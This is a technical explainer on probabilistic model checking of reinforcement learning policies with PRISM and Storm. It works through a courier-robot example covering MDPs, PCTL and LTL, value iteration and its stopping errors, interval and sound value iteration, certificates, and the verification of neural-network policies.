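# Probabilistic model checking of reinforcement learning policies and action sequences

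## What is being checked, and in what language?

Probabilistic model checking is a method for computing the probability that a system with random behaviour meets a precisely stated requirement. Its early uses were in randomised communication protocols and distributed algorithms. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and the method is used to check the learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. It can compute the policy's probability of failure, which may be unacceptably high even when the average reward is high.

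The check needs a model of the environment, something that chooses the actions, and a requirement written in a formal language called temporal logic. A probabilistic model checker runs the check, and the two most used are PRISM and Storm. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes three possible outcomes: the requirement holds, the requirement fails, or the checker runs out of time or memory. If the software has no bugs, a verdict that the requirement holds or fails is certain for the model, but the check does not establish whether the model matches the real environment.

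### Models, policies and action sequences

The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as having a finite set of states, a start state, a finite set of actions, and a function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking an available action a in state s leads to state s′. Labels such as "goal" and "crash" mark the states that a requirement will mention. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

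A courier robot with one delivery to make will serve as the example. In its start state it can drive fast or slow, with these results:

| Action | Reaches the goal | Crashes | Stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| slow | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Once the courier reaches the goal or crash state, it stays there with probability 1. If it remains in the start state, it chooses again.

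The MDP alone does not fix a probability of success, because it leaves the choice of action open. A policy closes it. A policy selects an action in each state, or a probability distribution over actions. Volk and colleagues let a policy consult the whole history of the run, and they call it memoryless if it looks only at the current state. Once a memoryless policy π makes all the choices, a purely random process remains, the induced Markov chain, with a single distribution for each state:

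T_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. If the policy always picks the same action in a state, the sum has one nonzero term, and the chain's transition probabilities are that action's row of the table. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) covers policies that randomise, whose chains combine the policy's action probabilities with the environment's transition probabilities. For example, a courier that tosses a fair coin to choose between fast and slow before each attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.70, crashes with probability 0.03 and stays put with probability 0.27.

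An action sequence is a list of actions fixed in advance, such as "fast, fast". It is equivalent to a policy that chooses each action by the step number, regardless of the state. The induced chain must therefore include the position in the list as well as the state, and it covers only as many steps as the list has entries. The courier example shows little of the disadvantage of ignoring the state, because it has only one state in which anything remains to be decided. On a real map, a robot that had slid left and one that had slid right would get the same next command. That command might not be possible in the robot's current state, so whoever builds the model has to decide what happens then.

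Reinforcement learning usually evaluates a policy by its value function, which is the expected future reward from a state (or from a state and an action) under that policy. Most algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ below 1. Suppose the courier gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, the value of the start state equals the probability of reaching the goal. With discounting, the two numbers differ because a late delivery adds less to the value than an early one.

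### PCTL: temporal statements with a probability bound

"Reach the goal without a crash" describes a run, the endless sequence of states that the chain passes through. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements. The version that most of this literature uses is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, and it has two kinds of formula. Path formulas are true or false of a run, and they use a handful of temporal operators:

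- X a, "next": a is true after one step.
- a U b, "until": b becomes true at some point, and a is true at every moment before that.
- a U≤k b, "bounded until": the same, with b becoming true within k steps.
- F a, "eventually": a becomes true at some point.
- G a, "always": a is true at every moment.

The grammar in Katoen's lecture notes, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, contains only the first three operators, since the others can be defined from them. F a is short for "true U a", and G a means that "not a" never occurs.

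State formulas are true or false in a state. They are built from labels, "and", "not" (written ¬), and PCTL's probabilistic operator P. P≥p[ψ] is true in a state if a run from that state satisfies the path formula ψ with probability at least p. The bound can also be >, ≤ or <. P≥p[ψ] is itself a state formula, so it can be nested inside another. For example, P≥0.9[F P≥0.99[G ¬crash]] is true if the robot has at least a 90% chance of reaching a state from which it has at least a 99% chance of never crashing.

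Three requirements for the courier come out as follows.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Reach the goal without a crash, with probability at least 0.97 | P≥0.97[¬crash U goal] |
| Do so within two steps, with probability at least 0.90 | P≥0.90[¬crash U≤2 goal] |
| Have at most a 2% chance of ever crashing | P≤0.02[F crash] |

Since a crashed courier never moves again, the "¬crash" in these formulas is redundant for this model. It would matter for a robot that could keep moving after a collision, because it rules out runs that reach the goal after a crash.

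In PRISM's notation, described on the manual page *The P operator*, the first formula is `P>=0.97 [ !"crash" U "goal" ]`. Storm accepts the same notation. With `P=?` in place of `P>=0.97`, the model checker computes the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run fulfils the path formula. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) calls this a PCTL query but notes that PCTL does not formally allow it. This form is still more informative, since a bare "fails" does not show by how much a policy missed the threshold.

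### The courier's answers by hand

Let x be the probability that a courier which always drives fast reaches the goal from the start state. It gets there on the first attempt with probability 0.90. With probability 0.05 it stays put and faces exactly the same situation again. So x = 0.90 + 0.05x, which gives x = 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. The policy fails the requirement of 0.97. For a courier that always drives slowly, x = 0.50 + 0.49x, so x = 0.50/0.51 = 0.980, and that policy passes. (A run in which the courier stays put for ever is possible, but its probability is 0.)

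Slow driving is more likely to deliver eventually, although each slow attempt is much less likely to deliver than a fast one. With no limit on the number of attempts, only the attempts that end the run matter. Among those, fast driving produces 18 deliveries per crash and slow driving produces 50. The coin-tossing courier scores 0.70/0.73 = 0.959 and fails. It could drive fast in a little under 20% of its attempts and still pass.

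A time limit reverses the order. The fixed sequence "fast, fast" reaches the goal within two steps with probability 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.945, compared with 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 0.745 for "slow, slow". Reaching the goal within two steps is a bounded property, which depends only on a fixed number of steps, while P≥0.97[¬crash U goal] is unbounded. Checking only one kind of property can lead to choosing the wrong policy for the other.

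| Formula | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| P≥0.97[¬crash U goal] | 0.947, fails | 0.980, holds |
| P≥0.90[¬crash U≤2 goal] | 0.945, holds | 0.745, fails |
| P≤0.02[F crash] | 0.053, fails | 0.0196, holds |

One can also check the formula on the MDP without choosing a policy. The formula then has to hold for every policy, so a lower bound such as ≥0.97 applies to the minimum probability over all policies and an upper bound applies to the maximum, as PRISM's *Property Specification*, an older manual page, explains. For unbounded reaching properties like the courier's, memoryless policies without randomness attain both extremes, so always-fast and always-slow are the only candidates. The minimum is 0.947 and the maximum is 0.980. P≥0.97[¬crash U goal] is therefore false for the courier's MDP, even though one of its policies satisfies it. A failed check on an MDP does not show that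 a particular policy fails.

The same steps work on models far too large to work through by hand. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game, Orchard, in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The full game has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.631. They then fix that policy, build its induced Markov chain and compute the probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives. It is 0.773, compared with 0.912 for a policy aimed at the cherries from the start. A good score on one requirement gives little idea of the score on another, so each requirement needs its own check.

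### What LTL adds

PCTL requires a probability operator in front of every temporal operator. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) gives an example that is awkward to express under this rule, the requirement that in 99% of runs every request eventually gets a response. The condition on each run is naturally written as G(request → F response), which puts one temporal operator directly inside another. Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows this. An LTL formula describes a whole run and contains no probabilities, and the checker computes the probability that a run satisfies it.

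Adding an extra P to make a formula fit PCTL's syntax can change its meaning. Suppose a system starts with a single request and answers it with probability 0.99. A run then satisfies G(request → F response) with probability 0.99. Replacing F response with P≥1[F response] gives G(request → P≥1[F response]). The request state does not satisfy P≥1[F response] because a response is not certain, so no run satisfies the new formula and the probability drops from 0.99 to 0.

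LTL can also describe behaviour that never ends. G F depot means that the robot keeps returning to the depot forever, and F G docked means that it eventually docks and stays docked. The courier needs neither formula because its runs end after one delivery, but they would be useful for a robot that works indefinitely. PRISM supports PCTL, LTL and PCTL*, which contains both.

### Where the logic and the tools came from

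PCTL appeared in the first half of the 1990s as an extension of CTL, an older temporal logic without probabilities, and at first applied only to Markov chains. Katoen credits the version for MDPs to Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*. Work on PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998, and the first public release followed in 2001, according to its developers, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024), in *PRISM*. Its modelling language has since become the de facto standard, and other checkers also read it. Storm was developed at RWTH Aachen University. Dehnert, Junges and colleagues (2017), in *A STORM is Coming*, released it after five years of in-house use because they found most existing open-source checkers too rigid for trying out new algorithms. Both tools were developed mainly to verify designs that people had written. *Probabilistic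 Model Checking* (2025) reports a clear shift since then towards using the method to produce policies that meet a specification from the start.

### How this differs from testing, and from checking one decision at a time

An alternative to model checking is to run the policy many times and count the successful runs. For the always-fast courier, 100 runs give an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about 0.044, but the true value is only 0.023 below the required 0.97. With 1,000 runs the margin shrinks to about 0.014, which is enough to reject the policy. Always-slow exceeds the threshold by 0.010, only slightly more than the margin of about 0.009 that 1,000 runs give. The model checker computes its answer from the transition probabilities, so the answer has no sampling error (the next section explains how it does this for large models). It can also check all policies at once, whereas a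 batch of test runs covers only the policy that produced it.

Simulation has the advantage of needing only a way to generate runs, not a list of all the states, so it can be used on systems far too large to check exhaustively. PRISM also offers it, under the name statistical model checking, and users can take more samples to get a more accurate estimate. Rarer failures require more samples. A policy that fails once in a million runs will most likely show no failures in 10,000.

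Most modern policies are neural networks, and another line of work examines the network itself. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish step-wise from multi-step verification. A step-wise check determines whether the policy can choose an unsafe action in a given state or any state close to it. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and its network scores the actions forward, left and right. The check covers every sensor reading within a small distance of the true one and shows whether "forward" ever gets the top score. Step-wise checks need no model of the environment, and Marzari et al. call the tools for them the most mature in the field.

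Multi-step verification examines what can happen over a whole run, as the policy and environment interact. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy which is robust at every single step can still become unsafe as small errors compound. The courier is a simple example of how single-step and whole-run results can differ. A step-wise check could prove that a network picks "slow" in the start state despite any plausible sensor noise. A single slow attempt crashes with probability 0.01. But the courier keeps trying until an attempt ends the run, on average 1.96 times, so its chance of crashing on the delivery is 0.0196, nearly double. Inspecting the network alone could not produce that figure, because it also depends on the environment.

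Probabilistic model checking is a multi-step method. It makes finer distinctions than the basic multi-step check, which determines only whether any run can reach an unsafe state. Both of the courier's actions can end in a crash, so every policy can reach an unsafe state, and the basic check cannot distinguish the policy that passes from the one that fails. Marzari and colleagues identify scalability as the dominant bottleneck for multi-step methods, because the number of states to consider grows so quickly when reasoning about whole runs.

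## How is the probability computed when the environment model is known?

The courier model has only one state where the outcome is undecided, so a single equation gave its probability of success. Models of practical size have thousands or millions of such states. A model checker builds the model from a short program, searches its graph for states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, and computes the other probabilities numerically. The numerical step needs the most care because the standard method can stop too early and return a probability far from the true value.

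### The courier as a PRISM program

The language of PRISM describes a model by its variables and by commands that change them. This is the whole courier:

```
mdp

module courier
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = start, 1 = goal, 2 = crash
  [fast] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.05:(s'=2) + 0.05:(s'=0);
  [slow] s=0 -> 0.50:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=2) + 0.49:(s'=0);
  [done] s>0 -> 1:true;
endmodule

label "goal"  = s=1;
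label "crash" = s=2;
```

- `mdp` gives the model type. The keyword for a Markov chain is `dtmc`, short for discrete-time Markov chain.
- `module courier` and `endmodule` enclose one component. A larger model can have several modules, and a state of the model is then a combination of values for all their variables.
- `s : [0..2] init 0;` declares a variable with the values 0, 1 and 2 that starts at 0. The text after the two slashes is a comment.
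- The `[fast]` line is a command. The action's name stands in square brackets, and the condition `s=0` says when the action is available. After the arrow come the possible results, each with its probability, where `s'` means the value of `s` after the step.
- The `[slow]` line has the same condition, so the courier has a choice between the two actions in the start state.
- The `[done]` line keeps the courier where it is after a delivery or a crash.
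- The `label` lines name the states that a requirement will mention.

The query `Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]` computes the highest probability of reaching the goal over all policies, and `Pmin=?` computes the lowest. Deleting the `[fast]` line and changing `mdp` to `dtmc` restricts the check to the always-slow policy. A fixed action sequence such as "slow, fast, fast" needs a second variable that counts the steps. Each command increases the counter, `slow` is available only when the counter is 0, and `fast` only when it is 1 or 2. A further command keeps the courier in place after the sequence ends.

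The checker turns the program into an explicit model by starting from the initial state, applying every available command and recording each new state until it finds no more. In the tutorial by Volk and colleagues, about 100 lines of PRISM code for the board game Orchard produce 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. Storm can also store the transitions as a decision diagram, a graph that stores repeated structure only once. The diagram for Orchard has 946 nodes.

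### States with probability 0 or 1

The checker finds the states that can never reach the goal by searching backwards from the goal along every transition with a non-zero probability. Any state that the search does not reach has probability 0 under every policy. In the courier's model, the crash state is the only such state.

Finding the states from which some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 takes more rounds. The checker begins with all the states and ignores any action that might leave the current set. It removes the states that can no longer reach the goal, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the courier example, the checker removes the crash state first. Both of the start state's actions can end in a crash, which is now outside the set, so the checker removes the start state next and only the goal is left. If slow driving never crashed, the start state would stay in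 the set, and the checker could assign it a maximum probability of 1 without any arithmetic. PRISM has four such searches, covering probability 0 and probability 1 for both the maximum and the minimum.

These searches use only the support of each action, the set of next states it can reach with non-zero probability. Lowering the crash risk of slow driving from 0.01 to 0.000001 would not change their result, but lowering it to 0 would.

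The searches save time, and the later steps depend on them. The crash state always leads back to itself, so its equation is x = x, which any number satisfies. The checker has to set x to 0 before it solves the other equations.

### One policy: linear equations

Once a policy has made all the choices, the induced Markov chain has one unknown for each state that the graph search left open. The unknown x(s) is the probability of reaching the goal from s:

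x(s) = Σ_s′ T_π(s, s′) · x(s′)

with x = 1 at the goal and x = 0 in the states that cannot reach it. The system has exactly one solution.

If a courier alternates between fast and slow driving, its next action is part of the chain's state, so there are two equations. Let x be its probability of success when it is about to drive fast, and y when it is about to drive slowly. Then x = 0.90 + 0.05y and y = 0.50 + 0.49x, which gives x = 0.948 and y = 0.965. For large chains, PRISM solves such systems with iterative methods like Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel, which repeatedly improve an initial guess.

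A PCTL formula with several P operators needs one computation per operator, starting with the innermost. An example is P≥0.9[F P≥0.99[G ¬crash]] for the always-slow courier. The inner formula is true at the goal, where a crash is impossible. It is false in the start state, where the probability of never crashing is 0.980. The outer formula therefore holds if the courier reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9. That probability is also 0.980, so the formula holds.

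### All policies: value iteration

An MDP has too many policies to check one by one. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are already 2^100 memoryless policies without randomness. Value iteration avoids the list by working backwards from the end of the run. Let x_k(s) be the maximum probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps. With no steps left, it is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Each round then adds one step at the front:

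x_{k+1}(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · x_k(s′)

For the courier's start state, the two candidates in each round are 0.90 + 0.05x_k for fast and 0.50 + 0.49x_k for slow.

| Steps left | Fast first | Slow first | Maximum | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.900 | fast |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.941 | 0.945 | fast |
| 3 | 0.947 | 0.963 | 0.963 | slow |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.972 | 0.972 | slow |
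| no limit | 0.949 | 0.980 | 0.980 | slow |

The best first action changes when the number of steps increases from two to three. Driving slowly mostly helps by keeping the courier able to try again, which matters more when more attempts remain. The two actions are equally good when the probability of success after a failed first attempt is 0.909. That probability is 0.900 with two steps in total and 0.945 with three.

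The best plan for three steps is therefore "slow, fast, fast", which succeeds with probability 0.963. The best memoryless policy randomly mixes slow and fast and succeeds with probability 0.949, compared with 0.947 for always-fast and 0.865 for always-slow. Bounded properties can thus need policies that count steps, and Volk and colleagues note that Storm represents such policies as finite-state machines. A policy learned by reinforcement learning can match them only if its input includes the current time step.

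The same procedure finds the worst policy when min replaces max. The values for the courier are 0.500, 0.745, 0.865, 0.924 and 0.946, rising towards 0.947. The worst first action is slow with up to four steps left, and fast with five or more.

For a property with a bound of k steps, k rounds give the exact answer, apart from rounding error. For an unbounded property, the values approach the answer without reaching it, so the checker needs a rule for when to stop.

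Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compare value iteration with its two main alternatives in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. One of these, policy iteration, computes the values of one policy, switches to any action that is better under those values, and repeats until no switch helps. Suppose it starts with the courier's always-fast policy, which has value 0.947. One slow attempt followed by fast ones would give 0.964, so the policy becomes always-slow, with value 0.980. Switching back to fast driving would not improve this value, so the method stops.

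Linear programming replaces the maximum with inequalities. For the courier, it finds the smallest x between 0 and 1 that satisfies both x ≥ 0.90 + 0.05x and x ≥ 0.50 + 0.49x. The first inequality requires x to be at least 0.947 and the second at least 0.980, so the answer is 0.980.

Volk and colleagues obtained 0.631357 or 0.631358 on Orchard from every method they timed. Value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration 0.24 seconds. The ranking varies from model to model. Hartmanns and colleagues found no best algorithm overall, but they consider value iteration, particularly its optimistic variant, a sensible default.

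### LTL: automata and end components

To check an LTL formula, the checker first has to turn the problem into one of reaching certain states.

Suppose the courier's goal is a fenced warehouse, where it moves between shelves A and B with no risk of a crash. The requirement, G F A, is that the courier keeps returning to shelf A.

1. **Translate the formula into an automaton.** An automaton is a small machine that reads the labels of a run one by one and changes its own state accordingly. For G F A two states are enough, "at A now" and "not at A now". The automaton accepts a run that visits "at A now" infinitely often. An automaton with this kind of acceptance rule is a Büchi automaton.
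2. **Form the product with the MDP.** Each state of the product is a pair, made up of a state of the MDP and a state of the automaton. Both change together at every step, and the probabilities are those of the MDP.
3. **Find the end components.** An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions, in which a policy can stay forever and still get from any state to any other. The two shelves form one. The start state does not belong to any, because each of its actions can lead to the goal or to a crash, and neither leads back. The crash state forms another, but a run that stays there never visits A.
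4. **Compute the probability of reaching a good one.** In this example the good component is the pair of shelves. The courier gets there with a maximum probability of 0.980, so this is also the maximum probability of G F A.

The method works because, under any policy, a run settles into some end component with probability 1. There, a policy can visit every state infinitely often, so a single accepting state makes the whole component good. To find the minimum probability, the checker computes the maximum for the negated formula and subtracts it from 1.

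*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) describes a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the maximal end components. It deletes every action that can leave the current set of states, splits what remains into parts whose states can all reach one another, and repeats this on each part until nothing changes.

If the courier has to go back on the road for each new delivery, the maximum probability of G F goal, an endless series of deliveries, drops to 0. Every action on the road can end in a crash, so no end component now contains both the start state and the goal. This is consistent with the 0.980 probability of success for each delivery, because the probability of 100 successful deliveries in a row is only 0.14. When every attempt carries at least some fixed risk of permanent failure, the probability of succeeding forever is 0, and a bounded requirement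 is more informative.

The automaton's state also works as a memory. If a robot has to visit A and then B, its best action at a crossroads depends on whether it has already been to A. A memoryless policy on the product can use this information. To run the policy on the original MDP, the robot has to keep track of the automaton's state.

Some automata are unsuitable for the product because they accept a run by correctly guessing what will happen later, and a policy cannot know how future random events will turn out. Checkers therefore use deterministic automata with a more complex acceptance rule, or automata that guess only in a limited way. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, use the limited-guessing kind. For example, their formula F G a ∧ G ¬c requires the agent to eventually stay in region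 a forever and never enter c. The automaton has to guess when the agent will begin to stay in a, and the product turns this guess into an extra action, so the policy chooses when to make it. Shao and Kwiatkowska trained policies on such products by reinforcement learning and then used PRISM to compute each policy's satisfaction probability. Earlier work had evaluated the policies indirectly, by their rewards or value functions.

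### How the cost grows

For PCTL, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and linear in both the number of operators in the formula and the largest step bound. The polynomial bound relies on linear programming, which Hartmanns and colleagues describe as the only known polynomial-time approach for MDPs. Value iteration and policy iteration both take exponential time in the worst case, but value iteration is still the more common choice. Each round takes one pass over the transitions, and variants of value iteration are the default in every tool that takes part in QComp, the field's tool competition.

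For LTL, checking time grows much faster with the length of the formula. The deterministic automaton for a formula of length n can have on the order of 2^(2^n) states, and the product multiplies this number by the size of the model. For MDPs, every algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, while for Markov chains single exponential time is enough. In practice, requirements are usually short and many have small automata, as G F A does, so the size of the model is more often the obstacle.

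### When value iteration stops too early

The usual rule is to stop when the values hardly change from one round to the next. This works well for the courier, where value iteration with a threshold of 0.000001 stops after 17 rounds with a remaining error of about 0.0000008.

Suppose a state stays unchanged with probability 0.9999998 and moves to the goal or to a crash with probability 0.0000001 each. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and its first round gives 0.0000001. This change is below the threshold, so the method stops and returns a value close to 0.

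A small change is misleading here because a great many more changes of nearly the same size would follow. If a state stays put with probability p, the remaining error is the last change multiplied by p/(1 − p). For slow driving this factor is 0.96, and for the state above it is about 5 million. (In reinforcement learning, discounting puts a fixed limit on this factor, so the same stopping rule is safe there if the threshold takes the limit into account.)

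Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so any error is always an underestimate. This can only cause a false alarm for a requirement such as P≥0.97[F goal], but it can let an unsafe policy pass for P≤0.02[F crash]. In the example, the true probability of a crash is also 0.5, and the method again returns almost 0. Long runs with a tiny risk at each step produce this pattern, and they are common in safety questions.

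The problem occurs in real tools. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a five-state MDP whose true answer is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.000001, both tools returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the threshold. A threshold of 0.00000001 improved the result to 0.7497, but neither run's output showed the size of its error.

### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs value iteration twice. One run starts from 0 and stays below the answer, while the other starts from 1 and stays above it. The method stops when the two are close enough, and the answer must then lie between them. These are the intervals for the courier's maximum:

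| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.982 |

After four rounds the lower bound exceeds 0.97, which already proves that some policy meets the courier's requirement.

End components can prevent the upper bound from coming down. Suppose the courier has a third action, "wait", which leaves it in the start state with probability 1. The maximum is still 0.980, but if the upper bound for the start state is 1, then the upper bound for waiting is also 1, and the start state's bound never decreases. Haddad and Monmege therefore simplify the MDP first. For the maximum, they merge each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that lead out of it, which removes "wait" here. For the minimum, they treat an end component without the goal as a failure, because the worst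 policy can stay there forever, so a courier that can wait has a minimum probability of 0.

Interval iteration gives a guaranteed result but can be slow. On Quatmann and Katoen's five-state MDP, it took about 300,000 rounds in both tools. For the state that returns to itself with probability 0.9999998, it would take about 66 million rounds to get within 0.000001 of the true value.

Quatmann and Katoen get tighter bounds from information that value iteration can collect as it runs. For a Markov chain, sound value iteration keeps two numbers for each state: x, the probability of having reached the goal within k steps, and y, the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. The ratio x/(1 − y) is the share of successes among the runs that have ended. If l and u are the smallest and largest such ratios over all the undecided states, each state's true probability of reaching the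 goal lies between x + y·l and x + y·u.

For the slow-moving state, one round gives x = 0.0000001 and y = 0.9999998, so the ratio x/(1 − y) is 0.0000001/0.0000002 = 0.5. There is only one undecided state, so l and u are equal and both bounds are exactly 0.5. Sound value iteration therefore finishes in one round, while interval iteration needs 66 million. An MDP requires more bookkeeping because the best action can change as the bounds move, and the algorithm must not lower the upper bound past the point where that happens. Most models benefit less than this example. Across 130 combinations of model and property, sound value iteration was on average about 20% faster than interval iteration.

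Optimistic value iteration instead runs ordinary value iteration, guesses upper bounds slightly above the result, and tests whether those bounds are valid.

### Exact arithmetic

These guarantees assume that the computer calculates correctly, but every floating-point operation can introduce a rounding error. In theory, policy iteration and linear programming give exact answers, but Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of MDPs on which the usual implementations of both fail. Each MDP has two chains of n states, and at almost every step a run may fall back to the beginning. The true minimum and maximum probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. At n = 20, ordinary value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500. Storm's policy iteration was correct only up to n = 20, and nine linear-programming solvers were correct only up to limits between n = 18 and n = 34. For larger n, all of them gave a maximum of about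 1/2. The smallest model on which a solver failed has only about 40 states.

Storm's exact engine solved these models correctly, though more slowly. It calculates with fractions, so the courier's maximum is 50/51 instead of a rounded 0.980392. Such fractions can become very long in large models. PRISM also has an exact engine, but its manual page on computation engines recommends it only for relatively small models.

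It takes less computation to keep floating-point numbers but always round the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The true value then stays between the bounds, although they may never get as close as the user wants. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) also supports its floating-point program with proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer.

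### Certificates that a separate program can check

A model checker is a large program and can contain bugs. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) have the checker produce a certificate with each answer, which is a short proof that a much simpler program can verify.

Verifying an upper bound requires only one number per state. To check the claim that no courier policy succeeds with probability above 0.981, the verifier inserts 0.981 into one round of value iteration. Fast driving gives 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.981 = 0.949, and slow driving gives 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.981 = 0.9807. Neither exceeds 0.981, which proves the bound regardless of how the checker found the number. Optimistic value iteration uses the same test for its guesses.

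The mirror-image test is not enough to prove a lower bound. The claim that some policy reaches at least 0.980 passes, because slow driving gives 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.980 = 0.9802. But if the courier can also wait, the false claim of 1.000 passes too, because waiting in a state with a claimed value of 1 gives 1.

Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a distance to the goal for each state, measured along a path that uses only actions that support the claimed value. For the claim of 0.980, slow driving qualifies and can reach the goal in one step. For the claim of 1.000, only waiting qualifies. Waiting never gets closer to the goal, so the start state has no finite distance and the verifier rejects the certificate.

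Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates imply correct bounds, and generated a verified certificate checker from the proof. They also extended Storm to produce the certificates, which helped them find bugs in their own code. Ordinary interval iteration in floating-point arithmetic often produced invalid certificates because rounding errors broke the inequalities. Directed rounding helped, as did smoothing, which mixes each new value with the previous one. Together, exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems.

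Producing a certificate typically multiplied the running time by up to 2 for exact policy iteration and by 1.5 to 4 for interval iteration. The verified checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. With more than ten million states, producing the certificate usually exceeded the 15-minute limit. The translation of the PRISM program into an MDP remains unverified, so a bug there would lead to a correct certificate for the wrong model. The code that exports the MDP and its certificate and reads them back in is also unverified.

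### What PRISM and Storm do by default

Neither tool gives certified answers unless the user requests them. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, the default for MDPs is still ordinary value iteration, which stops when the relative change falls below 0.000001. PRISM reports an error if this has not happened after 10,000 iterations. PRISM's *Computation engines* lists the hybrid engine as the default. This engine stores the model as a decision diagram and the computed values in ordinary arrays.

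The relative test divides each change by the current value. For the state that stays put with probability 0.9999998, the early changes are tiny, but so are the values, so the test does not pass. PRISM's value iteration would reach its limit of 10,000 rounds with an estimate of about 0.001 and report an error. With the `-absolute` option, it would stop almost immediately and return nearly 0. Raising the limit would not solve the problem, because the relative test would pass after roughly 900,000 rounds, at an estimate of 0.083.

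Storm's default method for MDPs is "topological", according to the source file *MinMaxEquationSolverSettings.cpp* in version 1.11.1.1. It divides the model into groups of states that can all reach one another, and solves the groups in order, starting with those closest to the end of a run. The answer's reliability depends on the method Storm applies within each group. The default precision is again 0.000001, which the file describes as a threshold for detecting convergence. With ordinary value iteration, this threshold does not limit the error. For a guaranteed error bound, users can select interval iteration in PRISM with `-ii`, and interval, sound or optimistic value iteration in Storm.

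## How is a trained neural-network policy checked?

The courier's policies are short enough to write into a PRISM program by hand. A trained policy is usually a neural network with thousands of weights, and no short rule describes what it does. But the check requires only the action the network selects in each state that can occur, and a program can find these actions by running the network.

### Building the Markov chain state by state

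Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool that connects Storm to policies from reinforcement learning. It takes a PRISM model of the environment, a trained policy and a PCTL formula, and builds the induced Markov chain as it goes:

1. Start in the initial state of the PRISM model.
2. Feed the values of the state's variables to the network and read off the action it selects.
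3. Look up that action in the PRISM model and add its possible next states, with their probabilities. Ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state, until no new ones appear. States in which the formula is already decided, such as the goal, need no further exploration.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm, which computes the probability.

The courier example needs only one query to the network, because only its start state has a choice. In a larger model, step 3 can leave out most of the states. In one of the tool's benchmarks, a taxi has to deliver customers without running out of fuel. The MDP has 8,576 states, but the trained policy can reach only 252. Storm found that this policy completes two jobs with probability 1, and the whole check took about five seconds.

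This procedure works with networks of any size or design because it uses the network only as a function from states to actions. A network with ten times as many weights takes longer to evaluate in each state, but the resulting chain has the same form and is no harder to check with Storm. Methods that translate the weights into constraints for a solver are much more sensitive to the network's size.

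The policy must be memoryless. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, and its action depends on both these numbers and the environment. The chain would have to include these numbers, which rarely repeat exactly. Some researchers have replaced the hidden state with a finite set of memory states, but *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden values.

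### Policies that choose at random

Many training algorithms produce a stochastic policy, whose network outputs a probability for each action. The first version of COOL-MC simplified such a policy by always taking its most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024) removed this simplification in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their method adds the results of every action with a non-zero probability, weighted by the probability the policy gives that action, as in the formula for the induced Markov chain.

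The simplification can reverse the result of a check. Suppose a network drives the courier fast with probability 0.3 and slowly with probability 0.7. Its most likely action is always "slow", so the simplified check gives a success probability of 0.980, and the policy passes the required 0.97. Under the actual policy, each attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.62 and crashes with probability 0.022, so the true probability of success is 0.62/0.642 = 0.966, which is below the requirement.

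Gross and Spieker compared the two methods on simplified versions of video games and a grid world with moving obstacles:

| Property | Most likely action only | All possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber: ever hit by a falling object | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
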